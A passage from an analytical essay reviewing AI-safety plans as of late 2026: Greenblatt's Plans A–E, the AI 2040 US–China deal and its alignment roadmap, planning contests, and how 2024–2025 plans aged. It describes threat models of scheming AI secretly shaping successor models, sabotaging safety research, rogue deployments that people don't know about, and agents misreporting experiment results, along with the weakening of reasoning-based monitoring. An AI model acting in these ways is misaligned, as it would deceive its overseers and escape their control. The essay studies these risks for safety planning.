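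For one researcher, 40 hours is about 2 percent of a working year, and the 100 hours Jones spent are between 5 and 6 percent. Neither seems unreasonable if done once. The objection that planning takes time away from research is stronger for people who do little else, or for a field that repeats the exercise every few months.

The size of the prizes would also have affected who entered. Gebauer's smallest budget included $15,000 to $25,000 in prize money, or $150 to $250 per expected entry. That is about $4 to $6 an hour if an entry takes 40 hours. The contest on latent knowledge paid almost $1,400 per proposal. Few people would have entered Gebauer's contest for the money at that budget, and senior researchers, who have the most other demands on their time, would have had the least reason to enter. If they stayed out, the contest would take less of the field's time but would also be less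 likely to produce a good plan.

### Whether judges can recognise a good plan

A prize only rewards good planning if the judges can tell which plans are good. No one has tested this for plans that run all the way to AGI, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence about a smaller task, judging proposals for safety research. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in the field, scored 135 proposals for experimental projects, all written by an AI model. Four of them scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

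Before discussion, when one researcher preferred the first of two proposals, another agreed only 53 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't help, and agreement afterwards was 49 percent. It reached 68 percent only among judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about after the discussion, which were fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. The final test has 92 pairs, all confident judgments in which one proposal scored at least two points higher out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree on these fairly clear cases 77 percent of the time.

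Judges' rate of agreement can differ from their accuracy. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, each has to be right about 87 percent of the time for them to agree 77 percent of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). Judges who agree 53 percent of the time could each be right about 62 percent of the time, which is better than the agreement rate suggests. But people who work in the same field share many beliefs, and if a shared belief is wrong, they will agree and both be mistaken.

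In 17 percent of the disagreements, somebody had misread the proposal, which discussion can fix. In 23 percent, reviewers had different expectations about how well a technique would work or how future AI would behave, and in another 21 percent they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. A plan for AGI consists largely of expectations about future AI, so judges would probably disagree about plans even more.

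Gebauer's reviewers would also have too little time. The researchers in *TASTE* spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, for projects meant to last roughly four months. Gebauer's reviewers would have 30 minutes for a plan that might cover the whole path to AGI. At that rate, a reviewer of a document as long as DeepMind's would have 12 seconds a page.

On this evidence, judges could probably separate the strong entries from the weak ones, but they couldn't reliably rank the strong ones. Gebauer's smallest budget would have paid the winner at least $10,000 and the runner-up at most $6,000, so a difference of at least $4,000 would have depended on something close to chance. Giving the shortlisted plans several equal prizes would make more sense. Judges could also record how confident they were and discuss the doubtful cases, which Gebauer had partly budgeted for. Two judges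 per finalist seems too few when judges disagree this much.

### Leaving the planning to AI

If human planning takes too long, one could wait and have AI systems do it, but *TASTE* is discouraging here as well. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60 percent of pairs, and nearly all the others did no better than chance. With only 92 pairs, each score could be off by about ten points, so small differences between models mean little. Baig and colleagues thought future models could close the gap, partly because Fable 5 reached 69 percent when the two proposals answered different questions. But general progress may not be enough, since Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents and still scored near chance.

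AI systems can already write plans that look good, which may be more of a problem than an advantage. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written research proposals with papers that people later published in the same fields. Experts who didn't know which was which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. A judge with half an hour per entry is likely to notice presentation first.

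Gebauer's estimate of 100 entries also assumes that writing a plan takes some effort. In late 2026 an entrant can use AI to produce a polished plan in minutes, so a contest held now could attract far more entries. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 800 applications in the first round of its fund for alignment research, then shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If three reviewers each spent 30 minutes on every plan, 800 plans would take 1,200 hours to review. The work would shift from writing plans to reading them, and experienced researchers would have to do much of the reading because AI models can't yet be trusted with it. A lab that leaves its planning until AI can help would face the same reviewing task, with even less time to do it if Byrnes is right.

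## Ryan Greenblatt's Plans A to E and the AI Futures Project's Plan A

In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt published *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI control, and he had commented on Hobbhahn's draft. He added a Plan E to the four in the title, describing five possibilities for how seriously the world might take AI risk and what people should do in each.

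Greenblatt also co-wrote the AI Futures Project's much longer *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A" and published in July 2026. Despite the shared name, Greenblatt's Plan A is one of five situations people might face, while *AI 2040* tells a detailed story in which the United States and China make a particular deal. Both address the uncertainty about what governments and labs will be willing to do, but in nearly opposite ways.

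### Five levels of will

Greenblatt sorts the situations by political will, which is roughly how much the people in charge would give up to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Greater political will usually means more lead time, which is how long a careful developer can spend on safety before a less careful one catches up.

In Plan A, countries cooperate closely and have about ten years. They invest heavily in safety and let AI capabilities grow slowly. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for a focused safety effort.

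In Plan C, the leading lab is two to nine months ahead of its rivals and uses that lead to work against misalignment. It then aims for a quick handoff, in which AI systems take over building their successors and keeping them safe. Greenblatt accepts that a handoff this rushed may be "janky".

In Plan D, the lab as a whole has little interest in the problem. A small team inside it uses a limited share of the computing power to have the lab's AI systems do safety research and to prepare a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. In Plan E, hardly anyone is making an effort, so the priority is to create more will to act, which would make one of the other plans possible.

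Hobbhahn's imaginary lab is in Plan C, where the leaders might accept some drawbacks to keep the model's reasoning readable. A small team in Plan D could hardly impose those drawbacks on its lab, and would do better to look for something less demanding, such as a monitor that reads the reasoning only on the most dangerous tasks. The amount of will therefore affects which research is useful, as well as how much of it a lab can do.

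### What the risk estimates imply

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent in Plan A and 75 percent in Plan E. The overall risk is the average across the five situations, weighted by how likely each one is. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 6.8 points.

Most efforts to create will are more likely to move the world by one step, for example from Plan E to Plan D. The four steps from E to A lower risk by a total of 68 percentage points, an average of 17 per step. Shifting 10 percentage points of probability up one average step therefore lowers overall risk by 1.7 points.

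The table shows how the calculation works. Only the 7 percent and 75 percent figures are Greenblatt's. The other risks assume that the four steps are equal, and the probabilities are invented.

| Situation | Probability (invented) | Takeover risk | Contribution to overall risk | Saving if research cuts the risk there by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 5% | 7% | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |
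| Plan B | 10% | 24% | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Plan C | 30% | 41% | 12.3 points | 2.5 points |
| Plan D | 35% | 58% | 20.3 points | 4.1 points |
| Plan E | 20% | 75% | 15.0 points | 3.0 points |

On these numbers the overall risk is about 50 percent. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from E to D, or from D to C, lowers it to a little under 49 percent. If the steps were unequal, it would matter a lot which one people worked on. For example, if the risk in Plan D were 50 percent instead of 58, moving 10 points from E to D would lower the overall risk by 2.5 points, while moving them from D to C would lower it by only 0.9.

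### Why Greenblatt favours Plans C and D

Greenblatt concludes that effort should go mainly to Plans C and D, and that a lot depends on the labs' employees and leaders. The table suggests why he favors those plans. Research that helps only in Plan A can't reduce the overall risk much, because the risk there is already low, at 7 percent. If Plan A had a 20 percent chance of happening, eliminating that risk would lower the overall risk by only 1.4 percentage points.

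Plan E accounts for a lot of the risk in the table, but the risk reduction in its last column mostly couldn't be achieved, because hardly anyone in that situation would use the research. In Plans C and D, the risk is high and someone at the lab is trying to reduce it.

This part of the argument doesn't depend much on the invented probabilities. Even if Plan A had a 40 percent chance and Plan D only 10 percent, a one-fifth cut in risk would remove about twice as much risk in Plan D (1.2 percentage points) as in Plan A (0.6 points).

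The conclusion depends more on whether people can change the situation they are in. Using the table's numbers, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers risk by about half a point. To match the 4.1-point reduction that research could achieve in Plan D, campaigners would have to move about 8 points of probability, raising the chance of Plan A from 5 percent to 13 percent. Regardless of what Greenblatt says about labs, someone who thinks a few hundred capable advocates could do that should work on politics.

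Hobbhahn and Clymer had also ranked their priorities, but a reader who disagreed with them had to argue about each measure separately. With Greenblatt's method, two people can find out whether they disagree about how likely a situation is, how dangerous it is, or how much anyone can do about it. The figures are still one person's judgement, though a well-informed one. Greenblatt came second out of 413 entries in a 2025 contest for AI forecasters, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

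### What *AI 2040* recommends

The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project said it had spent most of its time on the scenario for a year. Staff at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, also worked on it for months. If five of the six authors each gave it half of an 1,800-hour working year, the total is 4,500 hours, about as much as Gebauer's whole contest would have used. Most of this time would not otherwise have gone to alignment research, because the group's main work is forecasting, but some of Greenblatt's probably would have.

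The story begins in a world on course to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) by 2030. In the late 2020s, an American president proposes joint regulation to China, and China agrees. The two countries don't trust each other, so the deal has to hold even if both try to cheat.

*Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how this would work. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, which is fairly easy because only a few companies make them. They trace existing chips through sales records and large data centres' electricity use, which the authors estimate would locate 98.5 percent of them. All these chips go into data centres that each side can inspect. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet but could be ready in one or two years.

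The two countries then let AI improve up to a limit that they raise together. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. For several years, people use these systems to work on alignment, relying mainly on control for safety. If alignment is solved, humans hand over to AI around 2040.

The deal lasts about a decade because the authors think a much shorter one wouldn't leave enough time for alignment and a much longer one would probably collapse, as arms control treaties tend to. A longer deal would also give a government time to train a dangerous AI on the 1.5 percent of chips that nobody found, which the authors calculate would take more than ten years. And chips and algorithms keep improving, so eventually someone could build a dangerous system on hardware small enough to hide.

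This is much closer to an end-to-end plan than anything Jones found in January 2025. It has ordered steps, dates, and reasons for the dates, and it continues past alignment to questions such as how people live once AI does most of the work. In the plan, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036, and everyone gets a share of the proceeds. Its main gap is that it can't name the person in the leading role, since nobody knows who will be president in 2029.

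The AI Futures Project doesn't expect its Plan A to happen. It gives the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Even if the plan does happen, he thinks there is roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. That is about twice the 7 percent chance of AI takeover that Greenblatt gives for his own Plan A, but the figures aren't strictly comparable, since a catastrophe needn't be a takeover.

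### The alignment roadmap

The alignment roadmap, one of more than a dozen supplements to *AI 2040*, is for a much worse situation than the main scenario. Greenblatt and Larsen, who describe it as rough research notes, wrote it for a responsible lab 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals, which is roughly Greenblatt's Plan C. An author confirmed in the discussion of *AI 2040* that the roadmap assumes much less lead time than the main scenario.

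The roadmap has four phases, and the lab moves to the next when its AI reaches a certain capability or when the lab makes a decision, not on a set date. This partly addresses Vaintrob's complaint that plans go stale, because the order of the phases still makes sense if AI arrives two years later than expected.

The first phase, preparation, has already begun. It lasts until AI roughly triples the speed of the labour that goes into AI research. Greenblatt and Larsen think that until then, AI systems are too weak to pose a major existential risk directly or to transform safety research.

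After that point the lab has to take scheming seriously, because its AI systems could do real damage if they schemed. The systems are also very useful, so in this second phase the lab puts safeguards on them and gets as much safety work out of them as it can. Its biggest worry is that a misaligned system will secretly build its own goals into the next model. It worries next about AI systems sabotaging safety research and gaining political influence, for instance over the lab itself.

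The third phase is a pause. By default, it starts when the lab has an AI capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, whether or not anyone can trust it yet. The lab stops increasing its AI's general capabilities and spends most of its lead making this AI trustworthy. It saves the rest of the lead because the AI will need time after the handoff.

Suppose the lab can use five months of its lead. If AI makes safety research three times as fast early in the second phase and ten times as fast at the later pause (both figures are invented), pausing early gives the lab 15 months' worth of research, and pausing later gives it 50. But a lab that waits must work with more dangerous systems. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some extra risk of losing control in exchange for the better research.

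They list several exceptions. The lab should pause earlier if its safeguards won't hold that long, or if its lead is unusually large. It may also slow down earlier if its security is so bad that Chinese developers advance mainly by stealing from American ones. The lab would then lose little by slowing down, because those developers would slow down too.

The fourth phase begins when the lab hands over to its AI systems, which then have to prevent anyone else from building a misaligned superintelligence. One of Hobbhahn's readers had raised this problem. The AI systems might give rivals a solution to alignment that takes few resources to use, stay ahead of them, support regulation that stops them, or sabotage them. The roadmap leaves the choice to the AI systems, since they are setting the strategy by then.

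If alignment looks too hard for a handoff, the lab could stop and let its rivals overtake it, as Clymer had suggested for Magma. Greenblatt and Larsen think chief executives would almost certainly refuse. Another possibility is to simulate human brains on computers so that people could keep up with AI, but Greenblatt and Larsen consider this almost hopeless in the time available.

Greenblatt and Larsen say that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result even if a lab follows the roadmap. They recommend it as a good use of limited resources, but they expect labs to do something much less reasonable. They guess that labs will make AI more capable too quickly and never decide to hand over to it, and that people will instead become too slow to follow what their AI systems are doing.

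The warning is odd for a plan, but useful to readers who work at a lab. It gives them a reason to measure each model's capabilities and agree in advance who may order a pause, because by default a lab would continue past the point where a pause would help.

### Is a plan that assumes good government a fantasy?

Alexander explains that in *AI 2040*, America "makes only good choices" while other countries behave as they naturally would. Many critics focused on this premise. In the reactions Zvi collected, one reader called the scenario "pure fantasy" because it leaves out how the United States and China actually deal with each other. Others doubted that any deal could satisfy both countries, since China would insist on equality and America on staying ahead.

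A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the group had missed a more likely outcome. If voters fear AI and dislike the companies that make it, a candidate could promise to take over those companies, which is simpler to explain than a treaty. The reader also doubted that politicians would connect AI with China the way the group does.

Another reader accepted the deal and asked whether officials could make it work. In their story, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its AI smoother to use. Some academics suspect that the AI has also become more capable and email the American regulator. The regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worried that a data centre in the ocean would harm fish. By the time the regulator makes any progress, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the technique, and nobody wants a diplomatic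 fight over it.

This criticism is more damaging than calling the whole story a fantasy, because no single decision in it is especially foolish. The reader would rather destroy much of the world's capacity to make advanced chips, since factories are easier to control than ideas. One author replied in the discussion of *AI 2040* that this might be as good as their plan or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then matter much more.

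Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objected to having a big plan in advance at all. He thought governments should keep their options open and that societies do best by trial and error, with precautions for a few specific risks such as biosecurity. He also thought the detail in a scenario can make it look more coherent than it is, which is another version of the charge of false confidence.

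In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team agreed that events would never follow the plan exactly. They said the Normandy landings didn't either, but nobody could have coordinated an invasion without a plan. They also argued that their deal allows more trial and error than a race does, because it gives people an extra ten years to make mistakes and correct them. This is a fair answer about AI development but a weaker one about the deal itself, which requires governments to make a very large change before they have much experience of how it works.

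The team also denied that a detailed story can be made to support anything. They said they had often written up an idea that seemed good, then had to drop it because it contradicted another part of the scenario. They didn't give examples, but one of the plan's principles may show what they mean. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that buying time, publishing research and spreading AI widely would, on their own, create a new problem. The world would keep building data centres during the deal, so if it broke down, countries would resume the race with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power. The team therefore wants the new data centres destroyed if the deal breaks down.

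Readers still found gaps. One asked how the AI systems in the story become good enough at philosophy to advise on humanity's future. An author agreed that this might be very difficult and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The team also told Krier that it didn't love its proposal for limiting AI persuasion, and asked for a better one.

### Something to aim at

Kokotajlo answered the charge of fantasy by telling Axios for its *First look* (2026), "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good," even if the audience probably won't listen. Alexander wants voters to use the scenario as a minimum standard and ask whether any alternative a politician proposes would lead to a better outcome. He also thinks large political changes happen in crises, when people turn to whatever plan is ready.

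Zvi, who doesn't endorse the plan as written, gave Covid as an example. In January 2020 a proposal for months of lockdowns and trillions of dollars in payments would have sounded absurd, but within months governments were doing both. The pandemic shows that governments can suddenly take drastic action, but not that they will choose a complicated plan prepared in advance or carry it out well.

Hobbhahn's first reaction was that the plan needed too many unlikely things to go right. He then decided that this was because the problem is hard, and called the plan the best available. Soares, who in 2022 had challenged the labs to publish plans, doubted that it would work as written. He thought trying it might produce enough evidence to persuade leaders to shut down AI development completely, which he considered more promising.

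An ideal plan is more useful if carrying out only part of it still helps. Greenblatt thinks this is true of *AI 2040*, because inspections and openness about research would help a lot even without the rest. In a reply to the critique *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the plan's authors said much the same about a loosely organised deal. If they are right, a government could begin with inspections, which would still be useful if the treaty never came.

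One can roughly judge whether the ideal was worth writing down by estimating how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe. If that risk is 60 percent without a deal and 15 percent with one, and publishing *AI 2040* raises the chance of a deal by one percentage point, it lowers the overall risk by 0.45 points. That would be a very large benefit from a year's work by a small group. The 15 percent is Kokotajlo's figure and the 60 is an assumption, though he does think that AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. If *AI 2040* has no effect on governments, its value depends on what its readers learned. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios, so the group can get a politician's attention, but getting governments to agree to a treaty is much harder.

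### Planning for the conditions one gets or the conditions one wants

Greenblatt wrote each of his five plans for conditions that people might find themselves in. A researcher on a small safety team at an uninterested lab can start work from Plan D. The main story of *AI 2040* is of almost no use to her, because it assumes that her lab's government has already solved her biggest problem. An official who has to advise a president during an AI crisis would get little from Plan D and more from *AI 2040*.

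The designs also fail in different ways. If everybody prepares for the conditions they expect, they may help to bring those conditions about, because a treaty will be impossible if nobody has worked out how inspections would function. If everybody works on the treaty instead, the labs will be unprepared for the most likely outcomes. Zvi quotes one reader, Tyler John, who wanted plans that could adapt more easily but was helping to build the technology for inspections anyway.

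Planning by conditions is difficult because people may not know which conditions they are in. A lab's leaders can promise to spend six months of their lead on safety and then, with a rival three weeks behind, decide to spend two weeks. A team that had prepared for Plan C would suddenly be in Plan D. Such a team would be sensible to start with measures that take little enough effort to remain feasible under Plan D.

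Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested that people who disagree about the conditions could plan together by agreeing now on a list of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent, and committing to consider a slowdown if enough of them appear. People who think the danger is exaggerated could join because they expect the signs never to appear. Zvi liked the idea but couldn't see who would make the agreement or keep it, since people had already rushed past several of their former red lines.

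The two designs overlap. *AI 2040* includes short versions of the alternatives to its deal: sabotaging China's projects, using up the leading lab's advantage, racing, and shutting AI down. Barnett and Scher had done something similar in the report that Dickens admired. Greenblatt, who wanted most effort to go to Plans C and D, helped write both the ideal scenario in *AI 2040* and the roadmap for a lab with only a few months to spare.

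## How plans from 2024 and early 2025 look in late 2026

*AI 2040* and its roadmap are too recent to judge how well they have aged, so older plans are a better test of the complaint that plans go stale. Vaintrob thought the field absorbed new ideas within months. If he was right, a plan from 2024 or January 2025 should be out of date by December 2026.

But "stale" can mean several things. Suppose a town writes a flood plan. Its forecast may be wrong, because it predicted a spring flood and the river rose in autumn. Its measures may be obsolete, because it relied on sandbags along the bank and the water came up through the drains. Or it may have called for a pump that would have worked, but nobody bought one. A more recent plan might have helped with the first two problems, but not the third.

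### The plan many people had in 2024

*Have we already lost?*, a series of LessWrong posts from April 2026, describes the plan for "victory" as its author understood it in mid-2024. The author had helped write an early proposal for the labs' voluntary safety commitments, one of the plan's main parts.

The plan began with buying time, mainly by getting labs to promise to stop if tests showed dangerous capabilities. A distant second choice was to lead the race by enough months to be able to slow down. The labs would then build AI systems that made researchers perhaps two or three times as productive. They would align or control these systems with whatever techniques worked at that level, even if those techniques would fail on stronger systems. Finally, people would use the AI labour to work out how to make superintelligence go well, technically and politically.

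The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, but that there might be enough political will for conditional promises. It also assumed that people had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment without AI help, but that they could specify the problems well enough to hand them to AI systems, even if those systems were only good at tasks whose answers are easy to check.

In practice this meant investing heavily in Anthropic, building up evaluations, developing alignment and control techniques for current models, and laying groundwork in areas such as interpretability, where AI might later do most of the work. The author thinks the community largely did these things. One commenter objected that this was "the Constellation Plan", after a research centre in Berkeley, and that other people had been trying to keep different plans going. The plan is also a reconstruction. The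 author doesn't point to a 2024 document that contains it, and people tend to remember their old plans as tidier than they were.

Plans to buy time failed most clearly. According to the second part of *Have we already lost?*, labs were supposed to make further development depend on test results and halt if the results were bad. Most labs' policies turned out looser than that, many never mentioned withdrawing a model, and even Anthropic later relaxed its own. The American government elected in November 2024 then opposed or revoked much of what the author had counted as progress, and antagonised allies whose cooperation a treaty would need. AI also improved so quickly that the author could no longer rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028, which makes any plan that needs time less likely to work.

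The author also counts the more ambitious technical research as a disappointment, since neither mechanistic interpretability nor the Alignment Research Center's work on latent knowledge has been a major success. This weakens the 2024 plan less than it might seem, because the plan only called for preparing such areas for AI systems to work on later.

The bet on Anthropic is harder to judge. In 2024 many people doubted that the company could keep up with OpenAI, and by 2026 it had. But the author thinks Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, so if it is wrong about an important question in AI safety, much of the field will probably be wrong too. The author also wrote that the community doesn't really exist independently of Anthropic. Commenters thought this was exaggerated, and one called it plausible for technical work but false for governance, forecasting and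 public opinion.

Aligning and controlling AI systems has gone better than some people feared. The third part of *Have we already lost?* (April 2026), a retrospective on an old plan, says that improvised techniques kept working on stronger models and that nobody had seen a model deliberately sabotage a lab. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people knowing. This doesn't contradict the April post, since the agents could have been able to start one without doing so, but it made the hopeful part of the post look less secure within about two months.

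The last step of the 2024 plan got the least effort because many people hoped to improvise when the time came, and this now looks like a serious omission. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR updated its tests in November, and that models kept improving quickly at tasks with checkable answers but did worse at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The 2024 plan depended on getting alignment research out of systems like these, and to do that, people must either turn the open problems into checkable ones or be ready to judge a great deal of AI-written work themselves.

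### Checking Hobbhahn's post item by item

Hobbhahn's plan is easier to check because he published it and included dates. The table covers his forecasts, his assumption about governments and his main measures.

| What Hobbhahn wrote in January 2025 | Where things stood in December 2026 | Does it still make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: AI reliably does machine-learning tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | By the end of 2025, the best models did 5-hour software tasks about half the time, and probably 1-hour tasks reliably | Somewhat too optimistic about AI's speed |
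| 2026: AI reliably does 8-hour tasks, and sometimes does research good enough for a top conference | The best models finish tasks that take a person about a week, but are weaker at open-ended judgement | About right |
| 2027: AI can replace a top researcher at a lab | Not due yet, but AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic considerably | Still plausible |
| 2028 to 2030: mass automation of research, then of most other work | Not due yet | Too early to tell |
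| No major treaty, and no big new law in the US or UK | Two American states require safety frameworks, and no treaty limits advanced AI | Yes, as a working assumption |
| Keep models' reasoning readable, even at 2 to 5 times the cost | Researchers took up the idea, but the reasoning is becoming less dependable | Yes, but a plan can't rest on it alone |
| Monitor reasoning and actions closely | Common practice | Yes |
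| Test models' abilities and tendencies | Outside groups test many leading models and have more access than before | Yes, though the tests struggle to keep up |
| Reach Level 4 security before AI can replace a top researcher | Anthropic aims to finish a broad hardening in mid-2027 | Yes, and it is now urgent |

### The forecasts

METR rates a task by how long it takes a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this length was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the start of 2026. This doesn't show that models beat Hobbhahn's forecast for 2025, because he wrote "reliably" and the model fails half the time on tasks of that length.

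GPT-5 could do tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success but only 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to METR figures that the LessWrong user tdo (2025) gave in *tdko's Shortform*. That is a ratio of about five and a half. If the same ratio held for Opus 4.5, it could do tasks of about 55 minutes at 80 percent, well short of Hobbhahn's two to four hours.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. If a week is 40 hours and GPT-5's ratio still holds, that comes to roughly seven hours at an 80 percent success rate, close to the eight that Hobbhahn had forecast. This comparison is rough because METR has changed its task set and the ratio differs between models.

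Hobbhahn's numbers go from 30 minutes in 2024 to eight hours in 2026, a doubling every six months. That was near the long-run trend, so he had roughly extrapolated from past progress, which then sped up. Cotra's experience suggests that it's hard to do better even with more data. In January 2026 she guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours at 50 percent by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards with an estimate of 12 hours, and by early March she was calling her forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test the model well.

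Hobbhahn also forecast that AI would sometimes do high-quality novel research in 2026. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of this, the ability to choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. It used eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model being tested described each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried it out on a single chip with a limit of 40 hours of computing. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best of their attempts was the baseline.

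A model counts as twice as efficient as the expert if it needs 10 hours of computing to reach a score that takes the expert 20. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert standard (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The newer models mainly get to a good answer sooner, since the quality of their final results improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

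Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a problem to solve and made sure results came back quickly, but in real research, people often have to find their own problem and wait longer for results. *rTaste* (2026), which lets AI agents choose what to test, cites studies in which agents often failed to complete their experiments, reported results that didn't match their code, or misjudged when they had enough evidence. But by late 2026 AI does sometimes produce research good enough for a top conference, which is all Hobbhahn said it would do.

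His best-known forecast, that AI could replace a top researcher in 2027, isn't due yet. The most relevant evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case.

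Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the result put the world several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. He also noted that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They acknowledged that this was naive, since it assumes that the trend continues and that their eight problems resemble the work inside a lab. Still, 2027 looks less extreme as a date for replacing a top researcher than it did when Hobbhahn proposed it. The main reason for doubt is that top researchers are valued largely for their judgement, the area in which METR found models weakest.

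His assumption about governments held up too. California and New York now require safety frameworks, but he had allowed for a few voluntary commitments becoming law. As late as November 2026, Mowshowitz was urging Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the evidence missing from METR's report, which suggests that the American government was far from running AI development. Hobbhahn was less accurate about the government's attitude toward AI companies. He had pictured the government and the military protecting the leading AI project. Instead, according to *Have we already lost?*, the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a failed attempt at negotiation.

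### The measures

Six months after Hobbhahn asked labs to make sacrifices to keep models' reasoning readable, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Mikita Balesni had commented on Hobbhahn's draft, but the paper may well have appeared without the plan. The paper's recommendation was also much less demanding than Hobbhahn's, because a lab can consider a decision's effect and then go ahead anyway.

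The UK's AI Security Institute finds in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for overseeing AI systems. Hobbhahn's plan relied partly on readable reasoning, and this is the measure closest to being obsolete. But he had included AI control as a fallback, and he wanted labs to tell everyone as soon as they saw signs that reasoning was becoming unreadable. A plan that assumed reasoning would stay readable would be much less useful now. The original measure may also still be worth keeping as a weaker safeguard while people build others. The idea has even reached legal writing, where *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI mustn't become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

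Monitoring has come further. In January 2025 Hobbhahn thought that nobody had tried very hard to make simple monitors work, and he wanted every lab to have a full team building them. AISI now calls it typical to have one advanced AI agent check another's actions and reasoning. METR has also tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring of their internal agents, which Hobbhahn had thought more important than monitoring ordinary chatbots. Labs had commercial reasons to monitor agents anyway once they were letting them work on company code for hours. His measure was sound and people adopted it, but that doesn't show he was the reason.

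The same goes for evaluations. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers research on more than 30 leading systems, and METR has now had access to unreleased models at four companies. The conclusions people draw from the tests are the weak point. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and it didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. By November, METR thought AI was speeding up research in this way.

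METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more favorable about the next report, from August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have passed the company's early warning threshold. The company may have missed its own warning, which is a fairly serious problem for any plan that waits for one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow, so the tests may also get harder to build. Hobbhahn had asked for evaluations that predict the next model's abilities, and the surprise over Anthropic's acceleration suggests that people still need them.

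Security is the measure furthest behind schedule, since Anthropic's July 2027 target for hardening its systems may be too late even on the company's own forecasts. Hobbhahn also wanted security teams to get each new model about three months before customers, so they could use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. Something a little like this happened in 2026, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the public because people could use it to attack software. But Anthropic was responding to one alarming model, not following a rule the labs had agreed in advance.

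### What went wrong most often

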